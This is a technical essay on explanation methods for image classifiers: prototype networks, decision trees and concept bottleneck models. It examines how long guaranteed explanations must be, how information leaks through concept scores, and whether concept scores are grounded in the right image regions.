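Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of prototypes that top-k needed.

| Dataset | Prototypes stored | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
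|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

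The average number of prototypes needed to settle the prediction is below the customary ten only on MNIST. Wrong predictions need longer lists, probably because the network tends to assign them lower confidence, and when the predicted class leads by a small margin, less uncertainty about the unshown scores is enough to leave the prediction unsettled. Soria and colleagues suggest that an unusually long explanation could serve as a warning that the prediction is doubtful.

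The geometric algorithms instead count pairs of an image patch and a prototype. A CUB picture has 49 patches, so with 2,000 prototypes there are 98,000 possible pairs. With the triangle inequality, explanations on CUB contained 10,653 pairs on average. Correct predictions needed an average of 671 pairs, while wrong ones needed all 98,000.

The figure of 98,000 is hard to accept as the size of a minimal explanation. For a prototype of the predicted species, the worst case normally uses the lowest possible score, which is determined by the best-matching patch alone, so the pairs with the other 48 patches should be removable. More likely, the test never passed on these pictures, even with every distance stated. Soria and colleagues mention that errors in software libraries' distance calculations sometimes forced them to widen their limits. For CUB, 671 is therefore the more informative number,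 and it is still far too many for a person to read.

The 671 pairs are hard to compare with the 217 prototypes of top-k because a prototype's score is its highest similarity over all 49 patches. Soria and colleagues therefore multiply the top-k sizes by 49, which makes the geometric explanations look much shorter. A reader, however, still has fewer statements to read with top-k (217) than with the geometric explanation (671).

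### Are nearly all the usual explanations insufficient?

Soria and colleagues conclude that, for the models they used, nearly all original ProtoPNet explanations are "misleading, or optimistic". The averages alone don't show this. On Stanford Cars, correct predictions needed 12.3 prototypes on average. The average would be the same if 90% of them needed only 5 prototypes and the rest needed 78, and then the usual ten would be enough for that 90%.

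On CIFAR-100, the averages do support the claim. No prediction can need more than 1,000 prototypes, so an average of 896.6 means that at most about 10% of predictions need ten or fewer. For the birds, *Beyond $L_2$*, a follow-up by the same group, reports that a newly trained ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average, with a standard deviation of 218. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can fall far below its average, at most 34% of those predictions could need ten or fewer. So a list of ten fails the test for at least 66% of the bird pictures, but not necessarily for nearly all of them.

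Also, a list can fail the test and still be sufficient. Passing guarantees the label for every picture with the stated scores, but a list fails if any combination of unshown scores would change the label, even if no picture has that combination. The one-item list, for example, fails because the label would change for a penguin with a perfect royal beak, a perfect emperor beak, a perfect neck patch and no trace of royal crests. Top-k also has to add prototypes in order of their scores, even if a lower-scoring one would do more to settle the label. The sizes in the table are therefore upper limits on how many prototypes a guarantee requires.

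The CIFAR-10 results show how much the limits on the unshown scores matter. The CIFAR-10 network has only one patch per picture, so a pair is just a prototype and the two counts are comparable. Top-k needed 41.4 prototypes, but the triangle inequality needed only 8.7 on the same network, because the geometry ruled out most of the combinations that made the top-k lists so long. A user who sees only scores can't do this calculation, because it requires the distances between all the prototypes.

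Someone sorting ordinary bird photographs can reasonably ignore strange combinations, such as a bird with two beaks, but someone worried about manipulation can't, because Hoffmann and colleagues used crafted noise to give real pictures high scores in absurd places.

### The price of certainty

A guarantee has to cover every case the test allows, however rare, which can make an explanation much longer. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an extreme example. A model has 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has a weight of 1,000 and each of the others has a weight of 1. The model outputs "yes" if the weights of the features that are present add up to at least 1,250. For an input with every feature present, a guaranteed explanation must list 251 features, the first and any 250 others.

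Now suppose the explanation lists only the heavy feature, and a fair coin decides whether each of the other 999 is present. About 500 of them will be, and the model needs only 250 to answer "yes". Because 250 is almost 16 standard deviations below the average, the model answers "yes" with a probability above 99.9999%. Nearly all the features in the guaranteed explanation serve to exclude cases that would practically never occur.

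*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) presents explanations with a high probability instead of a guarantee as one response to human cognitive limits. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, state the problem as a search for the best explanation of limited size. If $S$ is a set of at most $k$ features and $x_S$ their values in the case to explain, the aim is to minimise

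$$P\big[f(z)\ne f(x)\;\big|\;z_S=x_S\big],$$

the probability that a random case $z$ with the same values gets a different answer. In their invented loan example, a guarantee needs six conditions, including the applicant's income, debts and employment. Two of them, an income of at least 65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income, leave an error of 2%. An applicant would probably prefer the shorter version, provided that it comes with the 2%.

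However, the probability depends on which cases count as random. Subercaseaux and colleagues flip a fair coin for each feature, but prototype scores aren't independent, since a bird that matches one woodpecker head will usually match others too. Koriche and colleagues let the user decide how closely the random cases resemble the one in question, so the error for the same two conditions can change with that choice.

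The search can also be hard. For neural networks, finding the set with the lowest error is, as far as anyone knows, even harder than the problems computer scientists call NP-hard. For linear models with coin-flip features, Subercaseaux and colleagues found a fast method that comes close to the chosen probability. It ranks the features by how strongly they support the answer and adds them in that order.

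ProtoPNet's last layer is linear, but it takes continuous scores and has many classes, so the method would need adapting. A simpler check is to collect ordinary photographs with similar top scores and count how many get the same label. This would give no guarantee, and few photographs might match on all ten scores, but it would measure how often the usual list misleads in practice.

### Decision trees have the opposite fault

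Prototype lists leave out facts that matter. By contrast, a decision tree explains a prediction by the path of answers that led to it. This path always determines the label, but it often includes unnecessary conditions.

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives an example from a small textbook dataset about when to play tennis. The tree checks humidity first and predicts play if it is normal. If humidity is high, the tree checks the outlook and predicts play only if the sky is overcast. On a humid, overcast day the path is "humidity high, outlook overcast", but the tree predicts play on every overcast day, whatever the humidity. A reader of that path would naturally think that humidity mattered, and might even take high humidity as a reason to play.

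This happens because a tree has to check its conditions in some order. For the rule "A or B", a tree that starts with A reaches B only when A is false, so one path contains "not A, and B" although B alone is enough. Starting with B creates the same problem for A. With 20 alternatives instead of two, every accurate tree has a path of 20 conditions where one would be enough.

In practice, paths in decision trees often contain unnecessary conditions. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, trained trees on dozens of public datasets with two standard programs. On average, 32.1% of the paths from one program and 46.9% from the other contained an unnecessary condition. In published trees from programs that search for the best small tree, the share was between 55% and 75%. One path in these trees had five conditions but needed only two.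 The largest gaps between the number of conditions in a path and the number needed occurred in very deep trees. One path in a tree for thyroid disease had 40 conditions, of which 5 or 6 were enough.

Unnecessary features are easy to remove from an explanation. The software lets one feature take any value and checks whether the label could change. If it couldn't, the feature can be removed. This took less than a third of a second on average for a whole tree. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) also gives efficient methods for shortening explanations further by accepting a small probability of error. These methods work for several kinds of model, including decision trees.

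Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, take such results to mean that even interpretable models must be explained. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), including Rudin, offer a different answer in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*. They rewrite the tree as a short logical formula, which keeps the tree's rule but discards the order of its questions. The tennis tree becomes "play if humidity is normal or the outlook is overcast". Every explanation taken from this formula contains no unnecessary conditions, and all trees that make the same predictions produce the same formula.

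The order of the questions in a decision tree is often arbitrary. On the COMPAS data, McTavish and colleagues counted an average of 12,785 trees of nearly the best quality, but only 2,135 different rules among them. On average, about six trees expressed each rule, with different paths and sometimes different rankings of which feature matters most. Rewriting a large tree can be slow, but checking whether two trees always agree is not. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) shows that this check only requires comparing each path in one tree with the paths in the other that end in a different label. The trees are equivalent if no input could follow both paths in any such pair.

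The redundancy is therefore a fault in the paths users see, but a weak argument against decision trees themselves. ProtoTree's paths may also contain unnecessary questions, though the experiments by Izza and colleagues covered only tabular data.

### Do sparser prototype networks need shorter lists?

Trimming can't rescue a ProtoPNet list, which is already too short to guarantee the label. A better approach may be to build networks in which fewer prototypes can affect the outcome. *Beyond $L_2$* extends the worst-case test to other designs and compares them. These are the top-k results on CUB, with standard deviations:

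| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes needed | Share of all prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 ± 218 | 16% |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 ± 44 | 31% |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 ± 156 | 3% |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 ± 38 | 2% |

PIP-Net needs about one seventeenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet and is only 1.2 points less accurate. The standard deviation of the number PIP-Net needs is twice the average, which suggests that most predictions need fewer than 18 and a few need far more. A list of ten may well be enough for some of its predictions.

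PIP-Net's design helps in two ways. Each patch's similarities to all the prototypes add up to 1, so a patch that strongly matches one prototype can only weakly match the others. The weights are also sparse and non-negative, so most unshown prototypes have no effect on a given class, and none can lower the predicted class's score. An explanation can list every prototype with a nonzero weight for the predicted class, which gives that class's exact score. It then needs only enough other prototype scores to show that no other class can reach that score. On Oxford Pets, this method reduced PIP-Net's average explanation from 131 prototypes to 30.

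The length of these lists depends on more than sparse weights. TesNet differs from ProtoPNet mainly in how it measures similarity, and on Oxford Pets its top-k lists contain 4.4% of its prototypes. That is about 16 if it stores ten per breed, fewer than PIP-Net's 30. ProtoPool's lists are short partly because it stores only about 220 prototypes. *Beyond $L_2$* tested all the networks without pruning, a common step after training that removes prototypes and would shorten every list.

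PIP-Net's shortest lists average 103 prototypes on Oxford Flowers. Even a list of 18 settles the label only for someone who has the weights and can work through the worst case for all 200 species. Software can do this in about a second and attach the result to the list, but the user then has to trust the calculation instead of following it.

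## Can concept scores carry information that their names do not express?

A concept score in a concept bottleneck model can carry more information than its name expresses. The model's label predictor receives only these scores, so a full list of scores and weights determines the label. This seems to avoid the problem of the short list, but a reader interprets each number only by its name, for example as "red wings: present".

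Suppose two equally common species both have red wings, so knowing that a bird has red wings doesn't help distinguish them. Now suppose a model scores "red wings" at 0.95 in every photograph of the first species and at 0.75 in every photograph of the second. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as "present", and the model's concept accuracy is 100%. Yet a label predictor with a cut-off of 0.85 separates the two species perfectly. The explanation that the bird has red wings is true, but it can't be the reason for the label because both species have them.

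If a user confirms that the wings are red, the software sets the score to 1. Every bird then scores above the cut-off, so the model always names the first species. This correct intervention lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%.

### Leakage in bits

Information theory can express this exactly. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label $Y$, which is 1 bit for two equally likely species. The mutual information $I(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$ is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces that uncertainty. In the example, $I(C;Y)=0$ bits for the true concept $C$ and $I(\hat C;Y)=1$ bit for the score $\hat C$.

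Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms. In task leakage, the score for concept $i$ contains more information about the label than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y).$$

In leakage between concepts, it contains more information about another concept $j$ than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat C_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j).$$

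The comparison with the true concept matters because real features are correlated. A bird with a black crown often has a black throat too, so a crown score should give some information about the throat. The score leaks information only if it reveals more about the throat than the bird's actual crown color would.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines a score between 0 and 1 for each form of leakage. The concepts-task leakage score, or CTL, is the amount by which $I(\hat C_i;Y)$ exceeds $I(C_i;Y)$, divided by the label's entropy $H(Y)$. It is 0 if there is no excess, and 1 in the red wings example. The score for leakage between concepts compares pairs of concept scores with pairs of true concepts.

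Other researchers define leakage as the information the scores add about the label once the true concepts are known, $I(Y;\hat C\mid C)$. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses this definition, as do Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another that also receives the scores, then estimate leakage as the difference in the classifiers' remaining uncertainty about the label. In synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate generally rose and fell as expected, but it was sometimes negative, which the true quantity cannot be.

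The two approaches can disagree. Suppose four equally common species cover every combination of red or brown wings and hooked or straight beaks. If the "red wings" score actually tracks the beak, it holds 1 bit about the species, as much as the true wing colour does, and its CTL is 0. But once the true wing colour is known, the score adds another 1 bit. Such a score would be right about the wings only half the time, so somebody would notice, but a score that replaced less of the wing information with beak information might go unnoticed.

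The conditional measure also misses leakage on CUB when it is computed over the full set of concepts. All pictures of a species carry the same 112 concept labels, which together determine the species. Once the labels are known, the scores can add no information about the species, so $I(Y;\hat C\mid C)$ is zero however much each individual score leaks.

### The first demonstrations

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage also occurs when the concept encoder is fully trained before the label predictor. Researchers had at first attributed leakage to joint training, which rewards the encoder for helping to predict the label.

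In one experiment, researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the MNIST handwritten digits and trained a model to classify the rest as odd or even. Its only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both were false for every remaining digit, so a label predictor given the true concepts should have been right 50% of the time. Given the encoder's concept scores, it was right 69% of the time.

A concept score varies with how far the image lies from the encoder's decision boundary. A digit that looks a little like a 4 therefore gets a slightly different score from one that looks nothing like it, even when both are classified as "not 4". Both concept scores correlated at about −0.7 with the main direction in which the digits vary, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

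Mahinpei and colleagues then tested concepts that had no meaning. They defined each one by dividing the space of possible pictures with a random hyperplane, the 784-dimensional equivalent of a straight line, and calling one side "true". They made up to 100 such concepts. The task was again to tell whether a digit was even, this time using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from the true yes-or-no values | Accuracy from the scores |
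|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received the pixels directly reached 99%. With enough random concepts, then, most of the picture gets through.

Only the gap between the two columns is leakage as defined above. The middle column shows that the true values of meaningless concepts are also informative, because a hundred yes-or-no answers about where a picture lies narrow down its position. So good accuracy does not show that the concepts are relevant to the task, even without leakage.

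Their third demonstration concerned a missing concept. Each example had three independent coordinates, and the label was whether at least two of them were positive. The model had concepts for the first two coordinates only. If these have different signs, which happens half the time, the label depends entirely on the third, so nobody could be right more than 75% of the time from the two true concepts. Jointly trained models exceeded 90%. Each of the two scores predicted the sign of the missing coordinate with an AUC of about 0.75. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

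Mahinpei and colleagues tried to prevent this leakage by giving the model an extra, unnamed number to hold the information the concepts lack. The extra number didn't reliably capture the missing coordinate, and the two named scores still carried information that their names don't express.

These are toy problems with small networks. They establish the mechanism, but not how large the effect is in a model somebody would use.

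### What makes leakage worse

Parisini and colleagues trained many models on three synthetic datasets, on CUB and on photographs of skin lesions, changing one design choice at a time. Giving the concept loss more weight in joint training reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Leakage grew when the scores could take any value instead of staying between 0 and 1, because a wider range leaves more room for extra information.

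Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a label predictor that was too simple increased it in 7 of 9. If the label depends on a combination of concepts that a linear layer can't represent, such as "exactly one of these two", training makes the concept scores encode that combination instead. Designers usually choose a linear label predictor because people can read its weights, but that choice can increase leakage.

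Ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal this leakage. Two models had nearly the same concept accuracy (99.3% and 99.5%) and label accuracy (99.0% and 99.1%). But when Parisini and colleagues replaced all the scores with the true concepts, the first model did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the second fell 30 percentage points short of it. Their leakage score clearly separated the two models. Across datasets, the score's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 (skin lesions) to 0.84, and was 0.72 for CUB.

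Concept embedding models leak information by design, because training supervises only the score that the user sees and leaves the vectors behind it free to hold anything useful for the task. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which up to 90% of the CUB concepts were missing from training and the accuracy of these models stayed essentially the same, so the models were evidently not relying on those concepts. More concept supervision made the visible scores cleaner, but the vectors then held more information about other concepts.

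### Binary scores and side channels

If the extra information is in the decimals of the concept scores, rounding them to 0 or 1 should remove it. Once red wings are scored as 1 for both species, the label predictor can no longer tell them apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on datasets whose concepts carry no information about the label. Accuracy was high with graded scores and fell to about 50% with binary ones, as expected for uninformative concepts.

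A binary score can still carry extra information, but only if it is sometimes wrong. If the model marked the wings as "absent" for every bird of the second species, the label predictor could separate the species again, but concept accuracy would be only 50%. Parisini and colleagues count models with binary scores as free of leakage by construction, but they mean models whose encoder and label predictor are trained separately. The label predictor in these models is trained on true concepts, so it cannot learn to use patterns in the encoder's mistakes.

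Averaging can also make the prediction depend on the decimals again. Some models treat a score of 0.75 as a 75% chance of "present", draw binary values with that probability, and average the resulting predictions. Suppose the label predictor gives the first species a probability of 60% when red wings are present and 0% when they are absent. The average is then 57% for a score of 0.95 and 45% for a score of 0.75, which fall on opposite sides of 50%. Training the label predictor on true concepts as well works against this, because it would learn to predict 50% when red wings are present. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) adds this kind of training to a model that averages over binary concepts, and reports no leakage from it.

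How much accuracy a model loses by using binary concept scores depends mostly on the concepts. In Park's experiments, an otherwise standard model with binary scores lost 0.3 percentage points on CUB, where the concepts determine the species, and 1.3 points on CIFAR-100. The loss can be very large when the list of concepts is incomplete, as the next experiments show.

Marton Havasi and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2022. As Makonnen and colleagues summarise it, the concepts stay binary, and the model predicts them one after another, so that its prediction about the crown can inform its prediction about the throat. A separate binary side channel carries whatever else the label predictor needs, so this extra information doesn't have to be encoded in the concept scores.

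This is only a partial remedy, because the side channel has no named concepts and a prediction that depends on it remains unexplained to that extent. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that the channel recovers accuracy but reduces interpretability and the user's ability to intervene. A designer can, however, switch the channel off and measure how much accuracy is lost, which is impossible when the extra information is mixed into the score for "red wings".

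### Was there ever a bottleneck?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss encourages each score to contain all the information about its concept, but no term in the standard loss penalizes the score for containing other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire picture and still satisfy the objective, as long as the concept can be read from it.

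Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds the missing term, which penalises the squared distance between a concept's internal number and a target of +3 if the concept is present or −3 if it is absent. This penalty would pull the two kinds of red wing towards the same value, and the model also adds random noise, which blurs small remaining differences. The penalty reduces $I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)$, the information that the internal number $Z_j$ carries about the picture $X$ beyond the concept $C_j$.

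To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some known features off the concept list and trained probes to recover them from the internal numbers. The table shows the average share of uncertainty about these unlisted features that the internal numbers removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. MPI3D contains pictures of simple objects, and the label is the object's shape.

| Model | Unlisted features revealed, MPI3D | Label accuracy, MPI3D | Unlisted features revealed, CUB | Label accuracy, CUB |
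|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Standard CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| CBM with binary concepts predicted in sequence | 28.2% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The MPI3D accuracies are the most telling. The listed concepts say little about an object's shape, and the two models that really restrict themselves to those concepts are right about a quarter of the time. The standard CBM is right 99.9% of the time, so nearly all of its success came from information that no concept on its list names. (The sequential model's internal numbers reveal as much as the standard CBM's because the probes read them before rounding. Its label predictor sees only the rounded values.)

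The effect was much smaller on the birds. The strong penalty reduced the revealed share from 3.8% to 2.4%, each with an error margin of about one point, and lowered accuracy by four points. Concept accuracy hardly changed.

A low leakage figure can also mislead. On Shapes3D, another set of simple scenes, the weak penalty reduced the revealed share to 2.5%, but the model still classified the shape correctly every time, whereas the strictest version was right only 30% of the time. The probes tested for the colours of the floor and wall, not for the shape, which was the label and must still have been leaking in full.

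In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (March 2026), Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues added a leakage penalty to a model for news articles and captioned bird photographs. The model, f-CBM, is built on CLIP, a network that maps pictures and texts into a common space. f-CBM adds a smooth version of Parisini and colleagues' CTL score to the training loss and replaces the linear label predictor with one that learns a separate curve for each pair of concept and class. For example, the contribution of "athletic performance" to the class "Sports" can rise and then level off. The curves make the label predictor more flexible, and a person can still inspect each one.

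On the news articles, with four classes and the smaller CLIP, f-CBM had a CTL of 0.005 and an accuracy of 97.7%. A label-free CBM had a CTL of 0.388 and an accuracy of 98.1%, and the network without concepts reached 98.5%. In a separate comparison, the penalty alone reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy by only 0.2 points. As Moreau and colleagues corrected more concepts on the news data, only f-CBM improved consistently.

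The bird results are weaker, although the task had only 15 species. With the smaller CLIP, f-CBM reached 79.3% accuracy, 12 percentage points below the network without concepts. With the larger CLIP, f-CBM had a CTL of 0.045, compared with 0.025 for a CBM with independently trained halves, so the claim that f-CBM consistently leaks least doesn't hold there.

Results also need careful interpretation when a model is trained on the same measure used to judge it. CTL is calculated for one score at a time, so it can miss information contained in combinations of scores. Suppose two scores are each high or low at random, but they agree for one species and differ for the other. Neither score alone helps identify the species, so both have a CTL of zero, but the two together identify it with certainty. Moreau and colleagues found that leakage between concepts fell along with CTL, which is reassuring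 for pairs, but their measure of leakage between concepts also ignores larger groups.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped to invent concept embedding models, thinks the campaign against leakage is a mistake. He does not claim that leakage is always harmless. His argument starts from the observation that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, or formally that

$$I(Y;X\mid C)>0,$$

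so that the picture contains information about the label that the true concepts lack. Annotation is expensive, nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need, and lists written by language models have not closed the gap to ordinary networks either. A model without leakage can't use this missing information, however good its training. Its accuracy has a ceiling, and most users will not accept a large loss of accuracy for the sake of an explanation.

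He therefore proposes to control leakage instead of eliminating it. Suppose each concept's representation has a part that changes when a user corrects the concept and a remainder that doesn't. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the remainders together, $R$, hold the information about $Y$ that the concepts $C$ lack, so that $I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$. The second, localisation, is that the information about each concept is in the part that a correction changes.

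To encourage this he adds a term to the training loss, the label error after all concepts have been set to their true values. With the best possible label predictor, this error equals

$$H(Y\mid C,R)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;R\mid C).$$

Training can't change $H(Y\mid C)$, which depends only on the data, so it can reduce the error only by increasing sufficiency, $I(Y;R\mid C)$. The loss does not enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it emerges anyway, because networks tend towards simple solutions and encoding a concept a second time is unnecessary when training supplies its true value. This is a hypothesis, though his experiments are consistent with it.

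For the main experiment, he kept 7 of CUB's 28 attribute groups, which left 22 concepts. He compared a CBM whose halves were trained independently to a hybrid model that had the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers.

| | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Shared top-five weights per species, compared with an independent CBM | 4.45 of 5 | 4.31 of 5 |

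The hybrid was far more accurate, recognised the concepts just as well, and improved further when he corrected them. To test whether the hybrid simply ignores its concepts, he listed the five largest weights in the label predictor for each species (last row). Two independent CBMs with different random starting points shared 4.45 of these on average. The hybrid shared 4.31 with an independent CBM, although its label predictor took 522 numbers as input. Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.01.

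The extra loss also made other leaky models responsive to corrections. The trend held on four more tasks, including one that used only 9 of 85 animal attributes. On that task, however, models in which a correction overwrites the leaked information still lost accuracy.

He concludes from this that critics who call leaky models uninterpretable have not said what they mean by the term. The hybrid does as well as the strict model or better on the usual measures (concept accuracy, response to interventions and readable weights). He also argues that if the concept list is incomplete, even a strict model explains the label only partially, as human experts often do. Since both explanations are then partial, one might as well use the more accurate model.

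He is right about the accuracy, since the strict models in Almudévar and colleagues' experiments failed exactly where the concepts were inadequate. He also refutes the claim that leakage necessarily ruins interventions. Parisini and colleagues accept the same facts but advise designers to train several label predictors on the true concepts first. If none is accurate enough and no further concepts are available, they advise concluding that the task does not suit a concept-based model.

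### Does a model that responds to corrections explain itself?

Suppose that, in the example of four species with red or brown wings and hooked or straight beaks, the model has only the wing concept. Its wing score is almost always right, and an unnamed number records the beak. This is benign leakage in its purest form, because the unnamed number holds exactly the bit that the concept lacks, and the wing score holds everything about the wings. Whenever a user corrects a mistaken wing score, the label becomes right. Still, the explanation is true but incomplete, since it reports the wings and omits the beak. Red-winged birds with hooked beaks and those with straight beaks get different labels but the same explanation, "red wings".

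Responding to corrections therefore shows that a model uses its named concepts sensibly, but not that those concepts account for its prediction. The independent CBM and the hybrid both give only a partial account of what makes a bird a member of its species, but they differ in how well they explain their own output. The 22 concept scores fully determine the independent model's predictions, including its many wrong ones, whereas the hybrid's predictions also depend on 500 unnamed numbers. The two models recognise the concepts about equally well, so the hybrid's additional 25.7 points of accuracy must come largely from those numbers. For at least a quarter of the photographs, the hybrid is right where the independent model is wrong, and the hybrid's list of concepts generally won't show why.

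The overlap in weights doesn't remove this difficulty, because it covers only the five largest weights and leaves out the other 517. A concept score lies between 0 and 1, but the unnamed numbers have no such limit, and hundreds of small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The overlap is good evidence that the hybrid uses its concepts much as the strict model does, but it gives little indication of how often those concepts decide the outcome.

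Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network and picked 22 numbers in its second-to-last layer, which he never trained to recognise concepts. During training he only set them to the true concept values some of the time and penalised wrong species predictions. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the chosen numbers even came to predict the concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81. He rightly presents this as evidence that the extra loss produces localisation by itself. But it also means that an opaque network with hundreds of unnamed numbers can pass the intervention test, so passing can't distinguish a model that explains itself from one that doesn't.

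Corrections can even improve accuracy for the wrong reason. Concept embedding models are trained with corrections, and Parisini and colleagues found that this can make the vector for a concept's correct value more informative about the label than the vector for its incorrect value. For a red-winged bird, the "present" vector for red wings might then identify the species, while the "absent" vector holds little useful information. A user who confirms the red wings selects the "present" vector and improves accuracy, although the wing colour itself contributed almost nothing. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on CUB and one synthetic dataset, but not on the other three datasets they tested. According to them, a poor response to corrections proves leakage, but a good response doesn't rule it out.

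Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions also don't guarantee that a model responds well to corrections. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026), which he co-authored, proves that a correction can do arbitrarily great harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. In a simple case, the label predictor adds a concept score to an unnamed number that offsets the score's mistakes. If the user corrects the score, the offset remains and the sum becomes wrong.

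The problem matters most for partial corrections, because no radiologist or birdwatcher will check hundreds of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss applies only to the state in which every concept is correct. Verghese and colleagues found that it reduces harm in that state but does not reliably prevent harm when only some concepts have been corrected, especially if the concept list is incomplete. They add a second term that penalises each single-concept correction that increases the label error. Together, the two terms made harmful corrections considerably rarer and less damaging without reducing accuracy.

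A better intervention test still leaves the unnamed part of the prediction unexplained, but software could at least show how large that part is in a hybrid model. The model's label predictor is linear, so the total for each species is an exact sum, and the combined contribution of the 500 unnamed numbers could appear as one more line beneath the concepts. Readers would not learn what that line means, but they would see when it outweighed all the named concepts combined. This is harder with a concept embedding model, because the concept and the leaked information share the same vector. It is not possible with a standard CBM whose "red wings" score is 0.95 for one species and 0.75 for another, because that model has no unnamed part to display. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines the source of such accuracy on the CUB bird dataset.

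## Does an accurate concept score mean that the model saw the concept?

A concept score can be accurate even if the model did not use the part of the picture that the concept describes. Training rewards a concept encoder for using any feature that accompanies the concept in the training data. If all the curved-beaked birds in a collection, and no others, have speckled breasts, the speckles predict "curved beak" as well as the beak does. A score is grounded if it is based on the evidence a person would use to recognise the concept.

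Poor grounding differs from leakage. A "curved beak" score that is always exactly 0 or 1 and always correct leaks nothing, but the model may still compute it from the bird's breast instead of its beak.

CUB makes this shortcut especially easy because all photographs of a species share the same 112 concept labels. A network that recognises the species can output its memorised labels and reach 100% concept accuracy without checking each concept in the image. It would also predict a leg colour when a branch hides the bird's legs. The concept loss does not distinguish this network from one that inspects every part.

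### The first tests

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, computed saliency maps for individual concept scores. On CUB, the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg, with both joint and independent training. But they showed only a few examples and suspected that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

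In their other test, which didn't use heat maps, they trained knee x-ray models with one concept instead of ten. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of a single concept gave a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with a single concept score had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. Each score evidently contained much more information about the knee than the concept it was named after.

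*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested grounding by covering parts of the picture with black pixels. A grounded score should change a lot when the relevant part is covered and very little when an unrelated part is. On CUB, covering the relevant part changed an ordinary CBM's scores by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. For a concept embedding model (CEM), the changes were 0.035 and 0.034. In one example, the model's prediction for "tail colour" stayed the same when the tail was covered.

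The difference was larger for photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. An ordinary CBM's scores changed by 0.144 for the relevant object and 0.095 for an unrelated one. This is probably because a bowl can appear with or without a spoon, whereas the parts of a bird appear together.

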